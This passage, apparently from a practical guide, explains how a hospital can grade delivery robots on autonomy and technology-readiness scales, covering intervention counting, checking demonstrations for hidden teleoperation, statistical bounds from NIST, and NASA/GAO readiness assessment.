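*LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. CropFollow++, the navigation system on the sowing robots, turns each camera image into a heat map of where the rows and their vanishing point probably are, then keeps only the most likely point for each. Where plants are missing, the heat map spreads out, which indicates uncertainty, but the steering system still receives single points with no sign of that uncertainty. In 15 passes along an 8.7-metre gap in the planting, CropFollow++ avoided a collision once, while a new planner that used the whole heat map succeeded 14 times.

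The new planner kept the uncertainty information and steered more gently when uncertainty was high. That makes failures rarer, but it does not alert a supervisor to the ones that remain. For level 3, the robot also needs a rule for when to stop and send an alert. The 2022 poster describes work towards this, a monitor that combines several kinds of sensor data to predict failures.

The test for level 3 uses staged faults. While the supervisor works elsewhere without a video feed, an observer blocks a corridor with a bed, covers a camera, moves the robot to the wrong floor and traps it in a lift lobby. The observer lists the faults, and the supervisor lists the calls received from the robot. Any fault the robot neither solved nor reported is a silent failure. If silent failures happen regularly, the supervisor has to keep checking on the robot, and it remains at level 2.

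The hospital should then repeat the test with a second robot and make both fail at once, preferably at opposite ends of the campus. Ji and colleagues point out that when help has to arrive on foot, going to one robot changes how long the others must wait. Both robots must be able to wait safely. If either one can wait only where it blocks a fire door, the supervisor cannot leave it alone.

One person can supervise several robots without having reached "mind off". *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute underground competition run in which one person supervised four robots. The supervisor steered only at the four launches and during five interventions. Four robots can operate for a combined 240 minutes at most in such a run, so the average interval between interventions was at most 48 minutes of robot time. Between interventions,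 the supervisor watched live video and reviewed the robots' reports. The staffing looks like level 3, but the interval is closer to level 2 and the supervisor's attention was never free.

### Levels 4 and 5: leaving the site

Level 4 differs from level 3 largely in the infrastructure of the building or field where the robots work. The robots need a base where they can get a fresh battery and minor repairs without a person, and a reliable connection to someone who can help remotely. The obvious test is to run the robots for a weekend with nobody on site. Few hospitals would do this because porters and nurses are always around, so a hospital should instead check whether these staff are doing the supervisor's job without anyone noticing.

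The lack of a supervisor on site does not by itself show that a robot is above level 0, because someone may be steering it from another city.

Level 5 adds learning. *Levels of Autonomy for Robots* illustrates the difference with rain. At level 3, a person reorganises the day's work when rain is coming. At level 4, the robots check the forecast and decide when to go out. At level 5, they learn to do tomorrow's work today. Learning has little to do with how long a robot can go without help. A robot that never learns could still run for a month on an easy route, so learning is better treated as a separate feature.

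### What the hours are worth

The times in the table are a typical value, a goal and a maximum, not measurements of how long a person can safely look away or leave. In No-Till Farmer's account, people intervene "typically" every five minutes at level 1, an hour is the "target" at level 2, and "up to" eight hours can pass at level 3. Two assessors could easily put the same robot on different levels if one read eight hours as an average and the other read it as a maximum.

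Level 3 is also inconsistent. In its description, a team of robots handles unusual situations for several days, but the time between interventions is only eight hours. Visits for batteries and repairs, which the description mentions, may count as interventions. But Chowdhary gives the battery life of a TerraSentia as about four hours, so without a base that changes batteries, the robot would need a visit about halfway through an eight-hour shift. Since battery changes are planned work, the hospital should leave them out of its count of interventions and check that the supplier does too, so that their numbers are comparable.

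It is also unclear whether the interval applies to one robot or to the whole team. If each of the hospital's six robots needs help once every eight hours, the supervisor gets a call every 80 minutes on average when all six are in use.

Field results from Chowdhary's research group suggest how hard it is to go even an hour without an intervention. Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Visual Navigation*, reported an average of 485 metres per intervention for the group's first camera-based system, against 286 metres for one that used a laser scanner. The sowing robots with CropFollow++ later averaged 767 metres per intervention over 25 kilometres. At 0.9 metres per second, that is about 14 minutes, and an hour would take more than three kilometres. The average also leaves out the turns at the ends of the rows, where people turned the robots round by hand. Because someone had to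 be there for every turn, the operation as a whole was at level 1.

The figures fall sharply in harder fields. *Demonstrating CropFollow++* (Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues, 2024) reports 13 collisions in about 1.9 kilometres of late-season crops with dense leaves, or one every 146 metres, compared with 33 for the team's older system. In Tommaselli's trials, on rougher ground in late-season maize, CropFollow++ averaged 5.3 collisions in each 74.6-metre row, or one every 14 metres and roughly every 16 seconds of driving. Each time, a person put the robot back in the middle of the row. Collisions and interventions are not quite equivalent, since a robot may recover from a minor crash by itself, but the difference is still far too large to ignore. The same navigation system exceeded the level 1 figure in one set of fields and fell far below it in another.

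Intervals also don't measure severity. Suppose one hospital robot gets stuck behind a laundry trolley every half hour, while another freezes once a month in the middle of the road. The second robot would reach level 4 on time alone, but it is more likely to hurt somebody, and under "monitoring off" nobody would be watching when it froze. The grade should account for the worst thing that happened during the trial and the worst thing that plausibly could.

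The interval between interventions can also fail to reflect planned help. The supervisor's part in each road crossing is planned, so a robot could go for weeks without an intervention while needing a person's full attention on every trip. The tests of looking away and leaving should therefore determine the level, with the interval as a check.

The TALON bomb disposal robot has stayed at level 0 through many years of service, though some products may move up the levels. No-Till Farmer quotes the researchers' view that most autonomous robotic products "will go through this maturity lifecycle".

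On this scale, the hospital's robots are at level 2 in the corridors, provided they pass the test at visiting time. They already signal for help at the lifts, which is part of what level 3 requires, but they need help about once per 20-minute trip. A supervisor called that often by each robot will have little attention left for anything else. The robots are at level 2 at best at the lifts, and at level 1 at the crossing.

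### Finding out whether someone was steering

To apply any of these tests, the assessor must know whether a person or the robot is in control. A buyer who has seen only a video or a trade-fair demonstration often does not know this. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' site, complains that robot makers commonly speed up their videos, hide teleoperation and show only successes. It argues that every video should be labelled with its playback speed and whether the robot is autonomous or teleoperated.

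Some makers now volunteer that nobody was controlling the robot in their videos. Gizmodo quotes Brett Adcock, a founder of the robot company Figure, who wrote that one video involved "no teleop" (remote control by a person) and was filmed continuously at normal speed. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian firm, put the word "autonomous" on screen. Adcock's statement is more useful because each part of it could be proved false, while "autonomous" might only mean that nobody controlled the robot during the ten seconds shown.

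Payne, writing on the robotics site Robohub, separates teleoperation from scripting, in which the robot replays prepared movements. Payne also lists cables among the things to disclose, since a cable can hold a robot up, power it, or carry a fast connection to a computer or person elsewhere. With that in mind, the hospital could ask a supplier:

- Who was able to send the robot commands during the demonstration, and from where?
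- Did anyone steer, choose waypoints or approve actions, even briefly?
- Had the team mapped the place or programmed the movements beforehand?
- How many attempts did the team make, and what went wrong in the others?
- Did anyone move, restart or free the robot between shots?
- What did the cables and radio links carry?
- In normal service, how many people watch the robots remotely, and what can they control?

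Uncut footage answers some of these questions. It should begin before the robot starts, end after it has finished, and show enough of the surroundings to reveal anyone holding a controller. If passers-by walk at an unnatural pace, the footage has been sped up or slowed down. Uncut footage also includes the awkward parts, such as a long pause at a door or an engineer lifting the robot back onto its path. But it cannot show a driver in another building. The smoothness of the robot's movement is not good evidence either way, because a skilled operator can drive smoothly and a robot on its own may hesitate.

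Logs are better for detecting whether a person was driving the robot remotely. In the forest surveys, the researchers recorded all the signals from the robot and its autonomy system, along with everything the safety operator did, so they could mark which stretches the robot had walked on its own. The report on the underground run is more detailed and covers everything the supervisor did during the hour. It lists the launches and rescues, an order to drop two communication beacons, and three orders to one robot to return home while the supervisor was steering it through fog.

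The hospital should ask for a similar record, with the time and source of every command, and compare it with the film. A column that only switches between "manual" and "autonomous" is not enough, because real systems blend the two, and a robot may stay in autonomous mode while someone sets a new waypoint every few seconds. The record of connections to the robot is also useful, because a remote driver needs a live link and usually video. If part of the log is missing just when the robot got past a difficult obstacle, the hospital should ask why.

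A live trial is harder to stage. On the day, the hospital can choose the start, destination and time, and put an empty trolley where the map shows clear floor. In a closed corridor, with the supplier's agreement, it can also cut the radio link. If the robot keeps going and avoids the trolley, nobody is driving it remotely at that moment. If it stops, it may or may not have had a remote driver, because designers often make robots stop when they lose contact, and some robots do their computing elsewhere. The logs should then show what the robot was receiving before the cut. If the supplier will not release them, the demonstration shows only that the motors and wheels work, and the hospital should treat the robot as level 0 until its own trial shows otherwise.

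## Counting how often people step in

The hospital runs all six robots for two ordinary working days, a total of 120 robot hours, and records 30 interventions. The mean time between interventions is therefore 120 / 30 = 4 hours. Both totals depend on rules that the hospital has to write down before the trial begins.

### What counts

A robot hour is an hour in service, whether the robot is driving, waiting for a lift or standing at a ward until someone unloads it. Charging and repairs don't count, because a robot in its dock can't run into problems that require someone to step in.

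For interventions, the hospital uses these rules:

- Remote steering counts, even if the supervisor only backs the robot up by a metre.
- Approving a move counts if the request is unexpected, for instance when a robot asks whether it may squeeze past a bed. Every road crossing requires an approval, so those approvals are planned and don't count.
- Pushing, lifting or freeing a stuck robot counts, whoever does it. So does moving an object that the robot could not have got past.
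- Restarting a robot counts, even if it then carries on normally.

A Japanese team separated planned from unplanned help in the same way. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the team's runs at the Tsukuba Challenge, an annual trial of robots on public walkways. The robot had to stop at every crosswalk until an operator checked that it was safe to go on. The team's list of interventions leaves out these checks but includes the operator moving a traffic cone and an emergency stop for an oncoming vehicle.

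The robots' requests for help at crowded lifts, about one per trip, are a borderline case. The hospital sets aside time for them in the supervisor's working day, so it logs them separately as planned help. If the robots make 240 trips in the two days, with one request each, including the requests would cut the mean time between interventions from 4 hours to about 27 minutes. Anyone who quotes either figure should state whether it includes these requests.

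A supervisor may also need five commands to free one robot. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* counts all the safety operator's commands within a 10-second window of its forest surveys as one intervention, partly because different operators reacted differently. The hospital could instead count a new intervention only after the robot has driven by itself for a minute. Either rule works if the hospital keeps it the same throughout the trial.

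### What to write in the log

Three entries from the hospital's log might look like this:

| Time and place | Cause | What the person did | Robot stopped / person busy | Likely outcome without help | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14, lift 2 | Wheel caught in the gap at the door | Porter lifted it free | 2 min / 5 s | Lift stays blocked | Progress |
| 11:40, road crossing | Robot did not detect a fast van | Supervisor pressed the emergency stop | 20 s / 20 s | Possible collision | Safety |
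| 15:05, corridor B | Software froze | Nurse restarted the robot | 6 min / 1 min | Robot stays there until somebody comes | Progress |

The porter was busy for five seconds, but the robot blocked the lift for two minutes, so the log needs both durations. Whether an intervention prevented harm or only restored progress depends on what would likely have happened without it, which is a matter of judgement. If the software had frozen on the road, restarting it would have been a safety intervention.

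Published studies don't always separate the two kinds. In *WildOS* (2026), which tested a robot that searches for objects outdoors, the operator helped only if the robot had spent more than 60 seconds within a 10-metre radius without getting closer to its goal. If the operator had to stop the robot to prevent a collision, the run counted as a failure. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) counts an intervention whether the robot is about to drive into dangerous terrain or has chosen a route that it can only complete by doubling back, so the total doesn't show how many interventions were of each kind.

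### Hours, kilometres, trips or share driven alone

Suppose that in the same two days the hospital robots cover 200 km, of which people steer 600 metres, and that the 30 interventions keep people busy for 90 minutes in all. The hospital could then report any of these figures:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time per intervention | 4 hours | Rises if idle robots count as operating |
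| Distance per intervention | 6.7 km | Rises with long, easy stretches |
| Trips per intervention | 8 | Treats short and long trips alike |
| Share of distance driven alone | 99.7% | Leaves out help that doesn't move the robot |
| Share of time without help | 98.8% | Leaves out the number of interruptions |

Time per intervention is the most useful measure for planning a shift, because supervisors work by the hour. Distance per intervention is better for comparing robots that travel at different speeds, and trips per intervention matter most to ward staff.

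The share of distance driven autonomously is the least informative figure and usually the most flattering. A robot that drives 99.2 per cent of 100 km alone leaves 800 metres to people. That could be 80 interventions of 10 metres each, or one every 1.25 km, which would keep a supervisor busy all day. It could also be 2 interventions of 400 metres each, or one every 50 km, perhaps because the robot broke down twice and someone had to steer it back. Interventions that barely move the robot, such as freeing a wheel at a lift door, add almost nothing to the 800 metres even if they happen often.

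A robot's share of autonomous operation can also depend on whether it is measured by time or distance. The forest robots walked autonomously for more than 90 per cent of the mission time but only a little over 80 per cent of the distance.

*MOSAIC* (2026) reports a field test of a robot team for lunar missions in which the autonomy ratio was 86 per cent and unscheduled manual operation took up only 8.45 per cent of the time. However, robot downtime was 52 per cent, and technical problems kept one robot out of action for almost a third of the mission. Counting the downtime as operating time would roughly double the mean time between interventions.

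Completion rates don't show how often people step in. BTW Media examined the claim that Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on US pavements, completes 99.8 per cent of its deliveries. The company does not publish how many of those deliveries needed a remote supervisor. In *AURA* (2026), a pilot study of a pavement robot on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km, a person stepped in whenever necessary so the robot could finish every route. The study therefore reported the human share of the operation and the number of emergency interventions per 100 metres.

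### How much 120 hours can prove

Luck could have made the hospital's two days better or worse than usual. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains how to calculate the lowest mean that is still plausible. The method treats interventions as random events that occur at a constant rate. If T is the total number of robot hours and r the number of interventions, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is:

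lower bound = 2T / χ²(0.95; 2r + 2)

The divisor is the value that a chi-square variable with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom stays below 95 per cent of the time. For 30 interventions there are 62 degrees of freedom, and the spreadsheet function CHISQ.INV(0.95, 62) returns 81.4. The lower bound is 240 / 81.4, or about 2.9 hours. If the true mean were shorter, a 120-hour trial would produce 30 or fewer interventions less than 5 per cent of the time.

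When there are no interventions, the formula reduces to T / 3.00, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00.

The hospital can also work backwards from the mean it wants to demonstrate. NIST provides factors for this, which the hospital multiplies by the target:

| Interventions in the trial | Factor | Robot hours to support an 8-hour mean | Robot hours to support a 3-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|
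| 0 | 3.00 | 24 | 216 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 38 | 341 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 73 | 659 |
| 8 | 14.43 | 115 | 1,039 |
| 9 | 15.70 | 126 | 1,130 |

On the field-robot scale, "mind off" requires a mean of 8 hours between interventions. To support that mean, 120 hours may contain at most 8 interventions; the hospital had 30. Eight interventions in 120 hours would give a simple average of 15 hours, so a supplier whose average is exactly 8 hours has not yet shown that the true mean is that long.

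A trial that allows no interventions is the quickest way to support a claim that a robot meets its target, but good robots can easily fail it. A robot with a true mean of 24 hours between interventions, three times the target, would pass a 24-hour trial only 37 per cent of the time. NIST therefore recommends allowing as many failures as the available time permits.

NIST lets assessors add up the hours of similar machines, so six robots running for 20 hours each count as one running for 120. The hospital's fleet could therefore complete the 24-hour trial in four hours. That would satisfy the formula, but a trial run on a quiet morning would miss visiting time, dusk and perhaps rain.

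The hospital should also set the length of the trial in advance, or it may be tempted to stop after a lucky spell. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests a control system for robots that handle objects, uses runs of fixed length, typically an hour. It counts an intervention when a task exceeds its time limit, or when the operator stops the robot and the robot needs help to recover.

The same calculation works for safety interventions alone. If 3 of the 30 interventions prevented harm, the average is one every 40 robot hours, but the lower bound is about 15 hours. At 60 robot hours a day, the average works out to one or two such interventions daily, but the hospital should be prepared for nearly four.

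### When the rate is not constant

Interventions often come in clusters. The two days cover 12 robot-days, with an average of 2.5 interventions each. If interventions occurred at a constant rate, a robot-day with 14 would be practically impossible. If one robot does need 14 in a day because its camera is dirty, the 30 interventions come from only about 17 separate problems, and the formula overstates how much the hospital has learned. The hospital should look at the counts for each robot and each day before it calculates a bound, and report the number of distinct causes as well as the number of interventions.

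Software updates change the rate too. NIST describes a system that failed ten times in 1,500 hours, with four failures in the first 175 hours and two in the last 500. Dividing hours by failures gives a mean of 150 hours between failures. Under the Duane model, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time, the mean at the end of the test is about 310 hours. An update can also make a robot worse, which would make the old average too optimistic. After each update that affects driving, the hospital should start a new count and keep the old one for comparison.

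The mix of easy and difficult hours matters just as much. Suppose the 120 hours included 60 quiet hours with 3 interventions and 60 hours at visiting time with 27. The mean time between interventions is 20 hours in the quiet period and 2.2 hours at visiting time, and the overall figure of 4 hours describes neither. If the hospital repeated the trial with 100 quiet hours and 20 busy ones, it could expect 14 interventions and a mean of 8.6 hours from the same robots. Separate figures for each place and time of day avoid this problem, though each then needs enough hours of its own.

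### What field studies have found

Early studies counted breakdowns. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) classified 44 failures from 13 studies of ground robots for military and rescue work. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) found the same range in 10 studies covering 15 models. Its data included the rescue work at the World Trade Center, two years of regular use of 13 robots, and eight field tests by a unit at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. In one study, robots failed 35 times in 32 days.

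The causes of failure varied between studies. In one, half the failures came from the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, while in another 54 per cent came from the control system. These figures are now out of date, and they don't measure autonomy, because a robot can go 20 hours without breaking down while a person steers it the whole time.

Newer studies that count interventions often report much shorter intervals between them. The 16 forest missions, in Finland, the UK and Switzerland, covered 4.1 km in 2.8 hours and needed 67 interventions. That is one every two and a half minutes, or every 62 metres. Three missions had none, while the worst had ten in 21 minutes. Most interventions required less than 20 seconds of manual driving.

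The forest researchers' means are lower because they averaged the stretches that the robot walked alone. Two interventions divide a mission into three stretches, so a 576-second mission with two interventions has a mean of 176 seconds by their method and 288 by simple division. The mean for a mission without interventions is the length of the mission, so it would have been higher if the mission had lasted longer. An assessor should check how each team calculated its means before comparing them.

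*ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites that moved 84 pallets in 303 minutes with 25 interventions, or about one every 12 minutes. People operated it manually for 13 minutes, 10 of them because of one fault in its satellite positioning. More than two-thirds of the interventions involved the collision detector, and usually someone only had to check that the way was clear and press a button. About a quarter required a trained forklift operator, and one required an engineer. The hospital could also log the skill each intervention requires, since a porter can free a wheel but probably can't repair a faulty map.

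The forklift needed help 2.5 times an hour in rain and 5.9 times in sunshine, when dust set off the collision detector and glare made pallets harder to recognise. But it rained for only about a third of the trial, so the lower figure is based on roughly four interventions. All the measured runs were at a single test site.

The robot at the Tsukuba Challenge did much better, completing a 2.8 km course six times in 6.6 hours with two interventions, an average of one every 3.3 hours. With so few interventions, the lower bound on the average time between them is only about an hour. The count also leaves out a collision in the last run. The robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's, but it freed itself without help. The hospital should log contacts with people and objects even when nobody has to help.

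*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports 4 interventions on a 400-metre pavement route for a new navigation method, compared with 19 and 11 for two versions of an older one. The difference between 19 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 11 and 4 is less conclusive. If those two methods were equally good and the intervention rate were constant, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12 per cent of the time.

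### Chosen routes, uncounted helpers and nervous supervisors

California asks companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a person takes over. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that a company can lower this rate by choosing the route, time of day and weather for its tests. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people try to score well on it.

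Safety can be a good reason to test two systems on different routes, but their total interventions are then not directly comparable. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) tested a full navigation system on seven routes but a simpler one on only four, because the simpler system would have been too dangerous near quarry edges and on long missions. Comparing totals would have favoured the simpler system, which skipped the harder routes. The paper compares interventions only on the four shared routes, where the full system needed two, 85 per cent fewer than the simpler one.

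*Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (Richter, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports autonomy rates of 93 to 100 per cent for a walking robot in three autonomous missions on Mount Etna. In another mission, an operator steered the robot to measure gases at an active crater. The rates exclude that mission, so they don't show how well the robot would have worked at the crater without an operator.

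Help from people nearby is easy to miss. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026), a study of the people who keep robots running in public places, describes a month-long trial of two talking robots at a university help desk. A rare software fault froze the conversation while the robot's arms kept moving, but somebody nearby usually reset it so quickly that the resets looked trivial. One day the main helper was in a meeting and nobody else was available. By the time the helper got back, the robot's joints were overheating.

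Hospital porters and nurses will also help the robots, and few will fill in a form to report it. The robots can record every stop longer than 30 seconds and every time someone lifts or pushes them. At the end of the shift, the supervisor asks the nearest ward about any unexplained event. An observer who follows one robot for a day can check how much help is missing from the log.

The number of interventions also depends on who is supervising. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour and could step in once per tunnel. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with intermediate or long experience, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were highly experienced,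 and because each person could intervene only once per tunnel, the experiment measured timing rather than frequency. Even so, a supervisor who acts at the first hesitation will record interventions that the robot didn't need, while one who waits will record fewer but may step in too late at the road.

When the robot stops making progress, the hospital can set a waiting time before a supervisor steps in, such as the 60 seconds in *WildOS*, as long as the robot isn't blocking anyone. Supervisors should never wait to test whether a robot will avoid an accident. Instead, two people can separately review the recording of each safety intervention and judge whether the robot would have stopped in time. The intervention stays in the count whatever they decide, and both opinions go beside it in the log.

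## Judging how mature the technology is

The count of 30 interventions in 120 robot hours measures how the hospital's robots performed on two ordinary days. To judge how mature the robots are, the hospital has to review the earlier tests that each part has passed and the service it has completed.

### The nine levels

NASA's current definitions of the technology readiness levels are in the systems engineering rules its staff must follow (NASA, 2023). NASA's examples are mostly spacecraft. The examples below follow a hypothetical radar that a delivery robot uses to judge the speed of approaching cars.

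| TRL | What somebody has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles, in published research | A paper shows that radar echoes reveal how fast a car is approaching |
| 2 | A possible application, still speculative | An engineer proposes a cheap radar for robots that cross roads |
| 3 | The critical function, by analysis and experiment | On a bench, a radar measures the speed of a moving target as accurately as the calculations predicted |
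| 4 | A rough version of the component, working in a laboratory environment | Radar, computer and software, wired together on a trolley, detect a car driving slowly across the firm's yard |
| 5 | A better version of the component, working in a relevant environment | On a test track, the radar detects cars at full road speed, in rain and near parked vans |
| 6 | A realistic prototype of the system, working in a relevant environment | A complete robot with the radar crosses the test track between moving cars |
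| 7 | A prototype of the system, working in the operational environment | The prototype crosses the hospital's own road in ordinary traffic |
| 8 | The finished system, passing its tests for the intended environment | The production model, with its final software, passes tests in all the conditions it is meant for |
| 9 | The finished system, working in real operations | The robots cross the road on daily deliveries, and the records confirm that they do it properly |

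A technology can work in its intended environment and still be below TRL 9. The small rover that landed with Mars Pathfinder drove on Mars, but NASA gives it as an example of TRL 7 because it flew as a demonstration for later rovers. The space probes Cassini and Galileo were at TRL 8 after they had passed their tests but before they flew.

An assessor should also record which version of the definitions a supplier used. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a short table on a NASA website, defines TRL 6 as a demonstration in an "operational environment". The 2023 rules, which take precedence over other NASA directives, use "relevant environment" instead.

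### Requirements, critical technologies and evidence

A grade holds only for a stated task and place, so the assessors first agree on the requirements. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, give the example of a technology that engineers had qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars. For the hospital, the requirements are the delivery task and the operating domain, including the speed of traffic on the road. A detector's task is much easier when cars travel at 20 km/h than when they travel at 50 km/h.

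The next step is to list the critical technologies. GAO counts a technology as critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements within the planned cost and time. The assessors work through two lists of questions, one technical and one about the programme, and a technology with at least one "yes" in each becomes a candidate. The technical questions include whether anyone has modified the technology, whether it will operate in surroundings it wasn't designed for, and whether it could interfere with the systems it connects to. The programme questions include whether the requirements are uncertain and whether gaps in understanding could affect performance. A hospital robot's wheels and batteries would probably get no "yes" on the technical questions, but its radio link to the lifts would get one because it has to work with another firm's machine.

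People assessing maturity tend to leave out technology they know well. GAO found in 2002 that the US Army had overestimated the maturity of Crusader, an artillery system, and had not identified all its critical technologies. The Department of Defense attributed this partly to the Army's long experience with some of them. A robot firm could make the same mistake with a laser scanner it has fitted to warehouse robots for ten years, if its next robot will work in a hospital with glass doors that the scanner may not detect.

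GAO also wants the list to name technologies rather than functions. "Road crossing" is a function, and nobody can test its maturity until someone has specified the cameras, detection software and brakes.

For each critical technology, the assessors then ask for evidence. At TRLs 6 and 7, this means test results that show who ran the tests, how the results compared with expectations, what went wrong, and how the developers plan to fix it. A sales video includes almost none of this information. At TRL 6, the assessors also need to know how the test site differed from the place where the robot will work. GAO advises them to interview the people who ran the tests and to check that the robot and the site were suitable.

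NASA's definitions don't specify how many successful tests a level requires. GAO expects enough repetitions, with consistent results, to be statistically significant. Suppose the hospital robots make 240 crossings in two days and their software detects every car. By the same 95 per cent bound that applies to interventions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.00 / 240, or one miss in 80 crossings, which would be three misses every two days.

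Who judges the evidence matters too. Beauchamp and Frerking report that technologists overestimate readiness, while flight project teams are too averse to risk. GAO generally recommends a team of three to five experts, independent of the programme if the result will support a major decision. The hospital might choose one of its own building engineers, a roboticist from a university and a safety officer, with the supplier's staff as observers. If the members can't agree, they should report both views and the evidence for each. Some agencies calculate the level with standard questionnaires. These make the process repeatable, but some experts GAO consulted worry that they encourage people to tick boxes without thinking.

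Finally, the assessors combine the grades by taking the lowest, not the average. A robot with five critical technologies at TRL 9 and one at TRL 4 is at TRL 4, although the average is above 8.

A system can also be less mature than any of its parts. NASA's handbook gives a lower level to parts that nobody has yet put together, and lets experienced engineers decide how much lower. Beauchamp and Frerking limit a component in isolation to TRL 5. To reach TRL 6, developers must either test the whole system or show by analysis that the connections between its parts are standard and that no new behaviour emerges when the parts work together. Analysis alone is hard to defend for a robot among pedestrians and cars. Its detector and brakes might both pass separate tests, yet a late detection could make the robot stop in the middle of the road.

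### From the laboratory to the real place

TRL claims about robots are most often wrong between levels 4 and 7, where the level depends on the kind of environment the robot was tested in.

A laboratory test shows that the principle works, but it need not reproduce the conditions the technology will face later. Beauchamp and Frerking's definition covers field sites as well as laboratories, so driving outdoors doesn't by itself take a robot beyond TRL 4. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that stress the new technology most. The operational environment is where the finished product will work.

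GAO recommends defining a relevant environment separately for each critical technology, based on what could make it fail. For a car detector, that means fast cars, low sun, rain and parked vans. For the lift software, it means a crowded lobby. A test track could therefore provide good evidence about the car detector but none about the lift software.

Beauchamp and Frerking follow terrain relative navigation through all nine levels. This system locates a spacecraft during landing by matching features in its camera images to images taken from orbit. The idea dates from 1989. The system reached TRL 4 in 2007, when engineers tested the algorithms on data recorded during a rocket flight. It reached TRL 5 in 2013, when a laboratory prototype with suitable hardware did the calculations fast enough for a landing. In 2015 the prototype reached TRL 6 by running in real time on a crewed helicopter,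 and TRL 7 by guiding an experimental rocket to two precise landings. The finished version completed its tests in 2020 and worked on Mars in 2021.

The data from the rocket flight supported a lower readiness level than the later laboratory test did, because in 2007 the algorithms processed the data after the flight, with no time limit and no effect on the rocket. By 2013 they were running in real time on hardware much like the final version. A robot developer who reports good results on recorded video from a hospital road is at roughly the same stage as the NASA team in 2007.

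The TRL 7 grade was generous, since the experimental rocket flew on Earth and the definition requires the actual operational environment. GAO typically expects TRL 7 before a technology goes into a larger system, but it accepts TRL 6 where testing in the operational environment would be impractical, as in space. A supplier could hardly claim this exception for a robot that will work on a hospital road, where testing is practical.

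These are typical claims from suppliers, with the highest level that the evidence behind them would support:

| Claim | What the supplier has done | Highest TRL |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects 99 per cent of vehicles" | Run the software on recorded video | 4 |
| "Proven in all weathers" | Tested the sensor on a tripod beside a road | 5 |
| "Tested in a hospital" | Driven a prototype through a closed ward, with staff acting as patients | 6 |
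| "Working in three hospitals" | Run prototypes that its engineers still modify every week | 7 |

Short trials also reveal little about wear. In NASA's guide, developers at TRL 4 identify the parts that limit a technology's lifetime. At TRL 5 they find out how those parts fail, at TRL 6 they show that the technology can withstand these causes of failure, and by TRL 8 they complete the life tests. A hospital robot that makes 20 trips a day, with one lift ride each, crosses the lift's door sill 40 times a day as it enters and leaves, or about 10,000 times in 250 working days. A demonstration with 50 lift rides would not reveal a wheel bearing that fails after three months.

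### Grading the hospital robots

Suppose the hospital's assessors collect the following evidence. They grade the road crossing twice, once with a supervisor watching the traffic, as happens now, and once with the robots crossing alone, as the supplier hopes they eventually will.

| Function | Critical technology | Evidence | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in corridors and on paths | Positioning and obstacle detection | Finished product, six months of daily deliveries on this campus | 9 |
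| Using lifts | Radio link to the lifts, software for getting in and out | Prototype software, working on the real lifts but still changing | 7 |
| Crossing with a supervisor | Video link and remote stop | Finished product, has passed tests at the kerb in rain, at dusk and with a weak signal, but is new to daily service | 8 |
| Crossing alone | Camera-based detection of cars | Detects slow cars in the supplier's yard but often misses fast ones on the hospital's road | 4 |

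The car detector failed its test on the real road. NASA's criterion for TRL 7 is documented test performance that agrees with the predictions, so a failed test doesn't count towards it. The successful tests in the yard used only slow cars, which leaves out the main difficulty, so they support no more than TRL 4.

The grade for the lifts depends on what the hospital requires. When a lift is full, the robots only have to wait and signal the supervisor, and they do this reliably. They have not yet shown that they can get into crowded lifts without help, so the grade would be lower if the hospital required that.

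As the hospital uses them now, the robots are at TRL 7 because of the lifts. If they had to cross the road alone, they would be at TRL 4. Having a supervisor watch the traffic raises the grade by three levels because the car detector is no longer a critical technology. The detector is no better, and the higher grade depends on the supervisor's time. A supplier who quotes a high TRL should therefore say what people were doing to help the robot when it was graded.

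### The same robots on a second campus

The hospital now wants to use the robots at a second campus across town. The corridors are similar, but the new site has a steep outdoor ramp, older lifts with no radio link, and a poor mobile signal near the road.

The assessors start at TRL 5, as under NASA's rule for heritage systems, but they do so even when only the surroundings have changed.

| Function | First campus | Second campus | Reason |
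|---|---|---|---|
| Driving indoors | 9 | 7 | Floors, widths and crowds turn out to be similar |
| Driving on the ramp | Does not apply | 5 | The robots have never climbed one as steep in service |
| Using lifts | 7 | 4 | The supplier has tried its adapter for older lifts only in a workshop |
| Crossing with a supervisor | 8 | 5 | The video link has not passed its tests with such a poor signal |
| Crossing alone | 4 | 4 | The tests in the yard are as relevant here as they were before |

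The second campus as a whole is at TRL 4 because of the lifts, even with a supervisor at the crossing. If the hospital kept the robots on the ground floor, they would not need the lifts and the grade would rise to 5. To raise it further, the hospital would have to test the ramp and the video link on site, which might take only a few weeks because the equipment already exists.

### How far robots in general have come

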